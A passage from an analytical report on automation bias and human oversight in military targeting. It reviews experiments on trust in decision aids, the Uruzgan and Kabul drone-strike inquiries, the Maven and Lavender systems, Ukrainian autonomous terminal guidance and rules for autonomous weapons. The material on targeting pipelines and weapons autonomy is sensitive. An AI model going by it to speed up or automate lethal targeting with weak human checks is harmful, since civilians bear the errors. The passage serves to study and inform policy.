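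This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. But a preference for human advice does not show how often people would catch a wrong target. Suppose, as an invented example, that officers approve 70 percent of mistaken recommendations from colleagues and 55 percent of the same recommendations from software. They would trust the software less and still approve more than half of its mistakes.

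Australian researchers found a third pattern, in which cadets largely ignored the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to imagine controlling a remote gun protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger who approached or passed a member of the patrol. Some clips had correct labels on people and objects, some had wrong labels, and some had none.

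The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred it for a second round. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues on the same experiment, offers some explanations. Many cadets stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. Some thought the clips were slow enough to judge for themselves. The cadets also remained confident when they were wrong, even with blurred footage. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

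### How both tendencies can be real

A person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion on the same shift. An operator who distrusts a system's alarms may still assume that nothing is wrong when it is silent. Skitka's students underestimated their aid but still followed its bad instructions, so people's stated trust in a system is a poor guide to whether they will check it.

The experiments also gave people different opportunities to think. Skitka's students were busy tracking a circle when an instruction appeared, and obeying it was easier than looking at the gauges. The participants in the aircraft task had to give an answer before they saw any advice. The Australian cadets could see the stranger and had little else to do. These differences probably explain part of the higher error rate among Skitka's students, although the tasks and participants differed too much for a direct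 comparison.

Automation bias is more likely when checking takes effort, when the person has other work, when the machine has usually been right, and when the person sees the machine's answer before forming their own. All four conditions are common in a busy command centre, and good software makes it more common for the machine to have usually been right.

Algorithm aversion is more likely when people have seen the machine fail, feel confident in their own judgement, or think a mistake would be terrible. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed the first effect in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite this and other research in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* as evidence that people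 penalise errors by algorithms more than errors by humans.

High stakes do not always lead people to make safer choices. In the Israeli experiments, rejecting the software's advice meant not approving a strike, which would spare civilians if the advice was wrong. But a ship's crew that rejects a correct missile warning may die. The Vincennes's crew trusted their colleagues over correct computer data and attacked an airliner as a result.

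### What explanations and training change

In the Israeli experiments, explanations made people as willing to approve a strike recommended by the software as one recommended by a human officer. That is an improvement if the software's advice is as good as the officer's, but it could be harmful if the software's is worse. According to the abstract, people also gave the advice "more thoughtful evaluations", which is a better sign than higher approval alone.

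In civilian experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues found the same year that people relied less on bad advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants liked these designs less than simple explanations, and that dislike could discourage an army from adopting them.

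Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies with 144 students, working either alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias. Half saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither the prompt nor a second person made a significant difference. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

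The difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something specific to check, while catching a missed alert requires them to keep watching everything, which is the work the aid was supposed to reduce. The West Point study could not test omissions because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

Making people answerable for their decisions may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this did not significantly improve it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Alberdi (2009) argues that training and new procedures cannot address every cause of what looks like over-reliance, and that calling it "over-reliance"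 can lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy.

### Volunteers, cadets and crews

None of these participants was in danger or could kill anyone. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli research as an experimental survey, and the West Point cadets received a tiny amount of course credit for about 12 minutes' work. The aircraft task had a time limit, but spending seven seconds with a picture is different from spending four minutes in a crew that believes a missile may be coming.

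Danger could change the results in either direction. A frightened officer may accept the first answer that seems to offer safety, or may refuse to fire on the basis of a machine's identification because the consequences are real. Experienced crews could also do better or worse than cadets.

The newer military experiments show at most that soldiers do not inevitably obey software and that the way it presents its advice affects how they respond. The experiments do not provide an error rate for an experienced crew reviewing hundreds of real recommendations over several months.

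### Ten thousand contacts

A reviewer's error rate is especially important when hostile targets are rare. Suppose software examines 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are hostile, and correctly classifies 95 percent of both the hostile and the innocent ones. It flags 95 hostile contacts and misses five, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones.

The software has therefore flagged 590 contacts, but only 16 percent of them are hostile:

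**95 ÷ (95 + 495) = 0.16**

As with Patriot, the share of correct flags depends heavily on how many contacts are hostile. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were hostile, the same software would flag 950 hostile and 450 innocent contacts, and 68 percent of its flags would be correct.

Now suppose that a person reviews every flag, approves all 95 hostile contacts and catches some of the mistakes.

| Review | Innocent contacts still marked as hostile | Innocent share of all contacts marked as hostile |
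|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 84% |
| Catches 60% of false flags | 198 | 68% |
| Catches 90% of false flags | About 50 | 34% |

Even the better reviewer leaves about one innocent contact flagged for every two hostile ones. To leave only five innocent contacts, the reviewer would have to catch 99 percent of the false flags. A real reviewer would also reject some hostile contacts, which the example leaves out. A reviewer who sees only the flags cannot find the five hostile contacts that the software missed.

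The West Point results do not show how often a reviewer would catch the algorithm's mistakes. The 8.3 percent figure for following bad advice leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm and kept their answer.

Those cases are common when the machine and the reviewer depend on the same bad data. Suppose that 300 of the 495 false flags come from a faulty database, and that the reviewer checks each flag against that database. The reviewer will approve all 300. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of the other 195, about 20 of those will remain, so roughly 320 innocent contacts will still be flagged instead of 50. The Gettysburg's crew had a similar problem because they and their computers relied on the same faulty IFF.

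A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each reviewer independently caught 90 percent of the false flags that reached them, about five of the original 495 would remain. With the faulty database, about 302 would remain, and adding more reviewers could not bring the number below 300. Catching those 300 would require evidence from another source, such as a radio call to the aircraft or a fresh look through a camera.

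## Inquiries into drone strikes and accounts of targeting software in use

American strikes in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010 and in Kabul in August 2021 killed civilians after several teams had watched drone video for hours. Software helped to fly the drones, but people interpreted the video. The inquiries into the two strikes therefore show how targeting can fail when very little of the judgement is automated.

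### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

An American special forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod at about 3 a.m. to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted, and intercepted radio calls urged fighters to gather. The team's air controller and the crew of a gunship overhead noticed vehicles heading towards the village, and a Predator drone began to follow the vehicles.

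The Predator's pilot, camera operator and intelligence coordinator sat in Nevada. In Florida, video analysts called screeners watched the same pictures and typed what they saw into a chat room. The pilot radioed information to the air controller, who was with the ground commander, an Army captain. The captain could not see the vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports that the chief screener had no direct contact with him.

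Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory from the inquiry's files, shows how the messages changed on the way:

| Local time | What somebody saw or suggested | What the next person heard |
|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | The screeners report a possible weapon on a man in the pickup. | The pilot tells the controller it is a "possible rifle". |
| 5:36–5:38 | The screeners report one child, then two. | The pilot reports two "possible children". |
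| 5:40–5:41 | The screeners see a man help a child into a vehicle. The Predator crew sees a scuffle. | The pilot reports the "potential use of human shields". |
| 5:45–6:30 | The captain asks for aircraft as a precaution. | Helicopter crews hear that American troops are already in a fight. |
| 7:10 | The chief screener writes that the vehicles seem to be leaving the area. | Nobody passes this to the controller. |
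| After 7:30 | The screeners report two possible children. The camera operator guesses they are about 12. | The pilot says "early teens", and later "only one adolescent". |

The crew demanded more evidence of children than of weapons. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report a rifle. When the camera showed a warm spot in the back of a truck, the camera operator said it was the passengers' guns. When the passengers got out without rifles, the crew assumed they had left them in the vehicles. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban.

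The vehicles turned west after two American jets flew over, but the controller suggested that they might be "flanking", or circling round to attack from the side. The chief screener wrote that they were too far from the troops to be doing that. An investigator later asked the controller whether the people in the vehicles could have done anything to prevent the attack, and he replied that they could have travelled north.

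The pilot defended the decision to treat the vehicles as a threat, saying it was "the most conservative call" because it protected the soldiers on the ground. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had understood "conservative" to mean holding fire. Both meanings are reasonable, but a crew that leans towards protecting its own side will more often mistake civilians for attackers.

#### Doubts that did not reach the captain

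The chief screener told the inquiry that nobody could tell from the video what the men were carrying, and that she had thought they could be hostile. The Los Angeles Times reports that she changed "children" to "adolescents" after judging them to be between 7 and 13. When the pilot reported an adolescent, the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous".

At the special forces command post in Kandahar, the night duty officer had been in the job for three weeks and did not wake his superiors. After the shift changed, Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer, watched the video and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. A colleague measured the distance as 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised that he saw no hostile act or intent and suggested a show of force instead of a strike. The command post then began arranging for helicopters to stop the vehicles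 so that soldiers could search them.

Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the next headquarters up, was pressing for a strike because he believed the vehicles were approaching Khod. He admitted he had missed an icon on the video display that showed their direction. A member of the inquiry team said the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from the village when first seen and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked.

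The captain knew nothing about the plan to stop the vehicles. To reach him, the command post would probably have had to send a chat message to Nevada, have the pilot radio the controller, and wait for the captain to switch on a satellite phone. Meanwhile, he had heard of more radio traffic about fighters gathering and concluded that they were surrounding him.

At 8:46 two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. Their crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. The passengers were unarmed. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together at night for safety, according to Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*. The military first said that up to 23 people had died. Holder reports that military investigators put the toll at up to 16, while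 most press reports put it at 27.

#### What the Uruzgan inquiries concluded

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the first inquiry, named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the captain's decision to attack, and poorly defined terms. He found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the vehicles were harmless. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that two command posts waited 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties.

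U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) lists the remedies, which included harder training scenarios, standard terminology, training for command posts in the field and new Air Force guidance on using drones. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the American and NATO forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. Army guidance later warned that words such as "flanking" could lead to unfounded assumptions about intent.

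A second inquiry, by Brigadier General Robert Otto, concluded that McHale had exaggerated the Predator crew's importance. Otto was reviewing an Air Force crew for the Air Force, his own service, which is a reason for caution. But three of the four causes McHale listed were not specific to the crew, which partly supports Otto's conclusion. The captain also had information the crew did not, including reports from his own checkpoints.

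Holder gives another reason why readers may blame the crew too much. The best-known document is a transcript of everything the crew said and heard. It includes the controller only when he spoke on their radio channel, and it leaves out the conversations in Kandahar. The crew's remarks were often ugly, but a comparable recording from a command post might have shifted some attention to the officers there.

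### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation from Afghanistan, an attack by ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. In a briefing published as CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), General McKenzie said that commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the American strike that followed. Some of these reports conflicted with what the drones were showing. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

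A team in Qatar, known as a strike cell, controlled the attack. It used up to six Reapers to watch a compound it associated with ISIS-K. When a white Corolla stopped there, the team followed it for eight hours.

| Local time | What the video showed | Interpretation at the time | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The Corolla stops at the compound, and its occupants collect a bag. | The car is part of the expected attack. | The team had followed the wrong car. |
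| 2:00–3:47 p.m. | Men load the boot at another compound. | They are loading explosives. | The containers apparently held water. |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a man approaches. | The man is a co-conspirator. | The people who died probably had no link with ISIS-K. |
| 4:53 p.m. | The missile hits, producing an unusually large fireball. | Explosives in the car have gone off. | A propane tank behind the car most likely caught fire. |

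The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. The strike team did not know that the compound where the men loaded the car contained the organisation's office.

The fireball seemed to confirm the original guess, because a car full of explosives would also have burned fiercely. Three days later General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that Central Command officials had assessed soon after the strike that civilians had died. Until McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, the command publicly acknowledged only that civilians might have died.

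The public accounts do not mention any analyst arguing during the day, as the Florida screener had, that the vehicle was leaving or harmless. CNN reported that the CIA warned about civilians, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what a person already believes.

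Said also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the strike, as Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports. He told reporters that the child's presence was not obvious and a viewer would have had to be looking for it. He found no crime, and the Pentagon disciplined no one.

His recommendations were to share information better during an operation, to review how teams check for civilians before firing, and to use a "red team", people whose job is to challenge the prevailing view. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says it is hard to understand why the military did not already do this. A red team might have asked how many other Corollas had made similar trips that day. Such a team probably also needs to speak directly to the person who decides, since in the Uruzgan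 case people raised good objections that never reached the captain.

#### Watching one car without knowing what was normal

McKenzie said that the threat had left no time to establish a "pattern of life", or how people in a place normally behave. The team had eight hours of video from several drones, but nearly all of it concerned one car. With nothing to compare it to, they could not tell whether collecting a bag or loading containers was unusual.

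CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses American military operations, found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan. It credits changes from 2009 onwards, including more attention to patterns of life, with reducing civilian casualties without apparent harm to missions. The Uruzgan strike happened eight months after McChrystal introduced new rules to protect civilians, so the rules did not prevent every such mistake.

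CNA concludes that human control of the trigger is not enough and that armed forces should do more of the checking before anyone has to decide under pressure. The two strikes support that conclusion, because in each case a person authorised the attack after colleagues had supplied a wrong description of the target.

#### The limits of an internal inquiry

The Uruzgan files are unusually complete, with more than 2,000 pages of appendices, but they don't establish whether the captain told the Kandahar command post he was about to attack. He insisted that he had, but an officer there insisted that they would have stopped him if he had. The transcripts of the reports that might have settled the question end at 6:50 a.m.

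Much less is public about Kabul. Said's full report is classified, and The Intercept (2021) notes that his one-page public summary left out the intelligence behind the strike. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, says that a freedom of information request made Central Command's own investigation public, in 66 partly redacted pages. Outsiders can therefore check the sequence of events better than they can check whether the original intelligence justified following the car.

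The investigators also worked for the organisations they were judging. McHale was a deputy commander in the force that carried out the Uruzgan strike, and McKenzie ordered the first investigation of the Kabul strike, for which he was responsible. Said came from outside Central Command but still worked for the Pentagon. McHale's severe report shows that insiders can be critical, but they are less likely to question the war's basic methods.

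Like accident reports, these inquiries cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because strikes that hit the intended fighter and decisions to let a suspicious vehicle go rarely lead to public investigations. CNA's figure of one half is the share of known civilian casualties that came from misidentification. It does not show how often American forces misidentified the people they attacked.

### Maven

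The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The first software drew boxes around objects such as vehicles and people. Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map. The system marks possible targets, tracks each one through the steps towards a strike, and can suggest which aircraft or gun should attack. That suggestion corresponds to level 4 on Sheridan's scale, and a person still has to approve the attack.

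A US Central Command official confirmed to Bloomberg that the military had used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024.

The most detailed public figures on accuracy come from the same Bloomberg article, by Katrina Manson, about the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps said its analysts correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in snow. The figures are nearly three years old, and the software has changed since. They also leave out false alarms, such as marking a tractor as a tank, which matter more for civilians.

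One targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Some of the time saved presumably came from no longer having to copy information between systems, which does not reduce safety. The figures do not show how much came from spending less time looking at the target.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who also worked on the comparison of Patriot and Aegis, studied the same corps in 2024. She reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to pursue or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

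In Uruzgan, a smaller team with all the information on one screen might have noticed that the vehicles were driving away and that the screeners doubted the threat. But a smaller team also has fewer people who might object, and a label that everyone sees on the same map can spread a mistake faster than a chain of radio calls. Kahn (2025) warns in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. The public figures on Maven do not show how often its users reject its suggestions.

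### Lavender

The main account of the Israeli system Lavender is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described software that scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It compared data about them, such as their phone contacts, with data about known members.

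According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred identifications and found about 90 percent correct. The people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name with a militant or were using a phone that had once belonged to one.

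If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. The real number could be higher or lower. The officers said commanders changed the score needed to count as a militant, and a lower threshold would normally produce more errors. Being on the list also did not mean that a person was attacked.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in these roles. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. This check would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker or a man who shared a militant's name. Other officers described similarly brief reviews of junior suspects.

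The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it was permissible to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two accounts agree that a system of this name existed and that people formally approved targets. They disagree about whether officers treated the software's output as a decision already made. The officers' descriptions are detailed and broadly consistent, which makes them hard to dismiss, but testimony from six people cannot establish what happened in every unit. The military could support its denial with records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected, but it has not released any.

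In the survey experiments, Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted human analysts. This does not refute Abraham's sources, because the participants had no long list to work through and no commander asking for more targets.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command said its forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed in March that US forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

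The details of how the military used the tools come from anonymous sources. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Cooper's statement is consistent with that report but does not confirm how many of the suggested targets the military attacked or how carefully anyone checked them.

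On the first day, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to its sources, Central Command officers had set the target using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the base.

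Many commentators blamed AI for choosing the school, but this is an allegation. Unnamed officials who described the preliminary findings attributed the mistake to human error and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The reported explanation that old data was to blame rests on these officials' accounts of an unfinished inquiry.

Old data would have been dangerous with or without AI, because target-ranking software and human reviewers would both have repeated the mistake if they relied on the same database. Software could also have helped by comparing the database with recent satellite images, which showed a wall between the school and the base. The number of targets on the first day made that comparison harder for people to do themselves.

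### Automatic final guidance in Ukraine

A small attack drone often loses its radio link in the last part of its flight, because it drops behind trees or hills or comes close to a jammer. Ukrainian units therefore use drones that can finish an attack by themselves. The operator flies the drone towards the target, places a box around the target on the video and locks on. Software then follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the link is lost.

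A drone that locks on to a target chosen by its operator is closer to an older guided missile that follows a locked image than to a weapon that searches for its own targets. While the link works, the operator can usually cancel the lock or steer the drone away. A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 90 kilometres an hour takes 20 seconds to arrive. If the link fails in that time, the operator cannot call off the attack, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

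Tracking software can also lose its target. If smoke or a tree briefly hides a vehicle, a simple tracker may then follow the background or a similar vehicle nearby. More advanced trackers recognise types of object, which helps them find the target again but can also lead them to confuse two trucks of the same type.

Most published figures measure how often drones hit their targets. The Royal United Services Institute estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that automatic guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would reduce the average number of drones needed per hit from almost seven to fewer than two.

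These estimates are based partly on what developers and soldiers said, not on a controlled trial. Units may also save the better drones for their best pilots or for easier targets, which would exaggerate the benefit. The estimates group several kinds of failure together, so a drone brought down by jamming in an empty field counts the same as one that switches to the wrong vehicle. When the link fails before impact, the operator also loses video, and the unit needs another drone overhead to see what the first one hit.

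## How the accident record is used in rules for autonomous weapons

There is little public evidence on how weapons that choose their own targets behave in combat, so people debating how to regulate them often cite accidents involving the Patriot and Aegis weapon systems and airliners. Some requirements in the main American policy and the UN talks relate directly to what went wrong in those cases, although neither the policy nor the talks are based on named accidents.

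### The American directive

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The current version treats a weapon that chooses its own targets as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must leave room for people to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive does not require manual control or a person "in the loop". A commander can meet the requirement by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates alone. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news outlet NOTUS, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop", though this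 may describe American practice rather than the directive's requirements.

The rules on interfaces and training are more specific, and several address faults that investigators found in earlier systems:

| Requirement in the directive | Earlier failure of the same kind |
|---|---|
| The interface shows what operators must do and "which actions the system will perform". | A Patriot officer ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that a battery would then fire. |
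| Operators get "transparent feedback on system status". | The Gettysburg's team did not know that its IFF was faulty. |
| Operators and commanders understand the system's limitations under realistic conditions. | Patriot crews had not practised spotting false alarms. |

The directive matches the lessons of these accidents but names none of them, so its drafters may not have had them in mind. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 version, later wrote at length about the Patriot missile system. The directive's definition of "failure" includes "faulty human-machine interaction" alongside jamming, decoys and coding errors, so a confusing console counts as a weapon failure even when nothing has broken. The Air Force boards that investigated Reaper crashes seldom treated a confusing console as a failure in itself.

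Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise the exempt weapons, and their intended targets must be equipment, not people. The exemption appears to cover Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes, although much of the accident evidence comes from those two systems.

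The exemption has a practical basis, since incoming missiles leave little time to approve each shot. But the exemption depends on the intended target, and the Patriot crews who killed three airmen in 2003 intended to hit missiles. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards for testing, interfaces and training.

Outsiders can't judge how strict the senior review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

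#### Proposed changes in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that people can monitor and correct.

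The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes a chapter on the future that describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from about level 5 on Sheridan's scale to level 6 or higher, where an attack can proceed even if the operator hesitates. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

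Congress may set firmer requirements. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require ways for operators to intervene, fail-safes for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The repository could supply cases in which someone noticed a mistake in time, which accident files lack.

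### Britain's policy and the UN talks

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy statement from Britain's Ministry of Defence, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The ministry also said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Like the American phrase, the British one does not specify how much time or information a supervisor needs.

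Countries have debated rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new measure. In 2016 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research introduced accident theory to the debate in a paper on unintentional risk, but the talks have focused on legal wording.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This had become "control and human judgment" by the time the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. United Nations transcripts show that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said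 that the words did not require "constant direct human control". The countries had adopted the phrase without settling how much supervision it required.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames Russia and the United States in particular for weakening it. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has a stake in how the result is seen. But the deletions matter to anyone hoping to apply lessons from accidents, because predictability and traceability are properties of the machine that affect whether its operator has a fair chance of exercising "human control".

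The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says that about 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

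### Scharre's argument about repeated failures

Scharre set out his case in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

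1. Complex, fast systems sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, and testers cannot reproduce every situation in a war.
2. A person who approves each attack can notice a mistake and refuse the next attack.
3. An autonomous weapon can repeat its mistake until somebody stops it or it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software may make the same mistake.
4. Therefore, one failure of an autonomous weapon could do far more damage than one failure of a similar weapon whose operator approves each attack.

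The accident record strongly supports the claim that automated systems fail in unforeseen ways. It also includes a civilian case of a system repeating an error. MCAS pushed the Lion Air jet's nose down more than 20 times because of one bad sensor. The evidence that a person would stop such repetition is weaker. The Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets within about 40 seconds, and its captain had ordered the first launch himself.

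There is no public record of an autonomous weapon attacking a long series of wrong targets, so estimates of the size of the danger rest mainly on reasoning. That reasoning is most persuasive for a battery with many missiles or a large group of drones. A drone with one warhead can make its mistake only once, though the mistake can recur if operators launch more drones before they find the fault.

### Bode and Watts on air defence

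Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, think the loss of control has already happened. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they examined automated features in air-defence systems around the world and several well-known failures, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. Their argument has this structure:

1. Over several decades, armed forces have automated the detection, tracking and ranking of targets, and sometimes the firing, leaving operators mainly to supervise.
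2. Supervisors have meaningful control only if they understand the system, know what is happening around them, and can question the machine's conclusions in time.
3. Air-defence crews have often lacked at least one of these.
4. Therefore, human control in such situations is largely a formality, and by accepting it, governments are setting a low standard for future weapons.

The Patriot accidents fit well with the argument that human control of a weapon requires knowledge as well as authority. Hawley had reached a similar conclusion about Patriot crews who had the authority to stop a launch but didn't know enough to use it. The Vincennes case fits less well because the ship's computers had the airliner's correct altitude, and the crew's own reports misled the captain.

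Bode and Watts also discuss Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian air-defence unit shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators said that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar properly, so the airliner appeared to be approaching from the wrong direction. The operator fired without permission. The operator had too much freedom to fire, so this serious failure of supervision is not an example of a human having too little influence over a machine.

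Studying only failures may also make human control look less effective than it is. To show that this control is usually a formality, researchers would need to know how often crews stopped mistaken engagements. The claim about standards needs less evidence. The United States treats supervised automation as ordinary by exempting defensive weapons, and governments could cite that practice when they interpret "human judgment" in a new agreement.

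### The case for autonomy

Larry Lewis made the opposing case in CNA's 2018 study of American operations. Others, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, have argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. Together their argument is:

1. People often misidentify targets. Misidentification accounted for about half of the known civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan.
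2. Some of these mistakes come from fear, haste and poor communication, which a machine might avoid.
3. Armed forces can also protect civilians through testing, better intelligence and checks made long before anyone fires.
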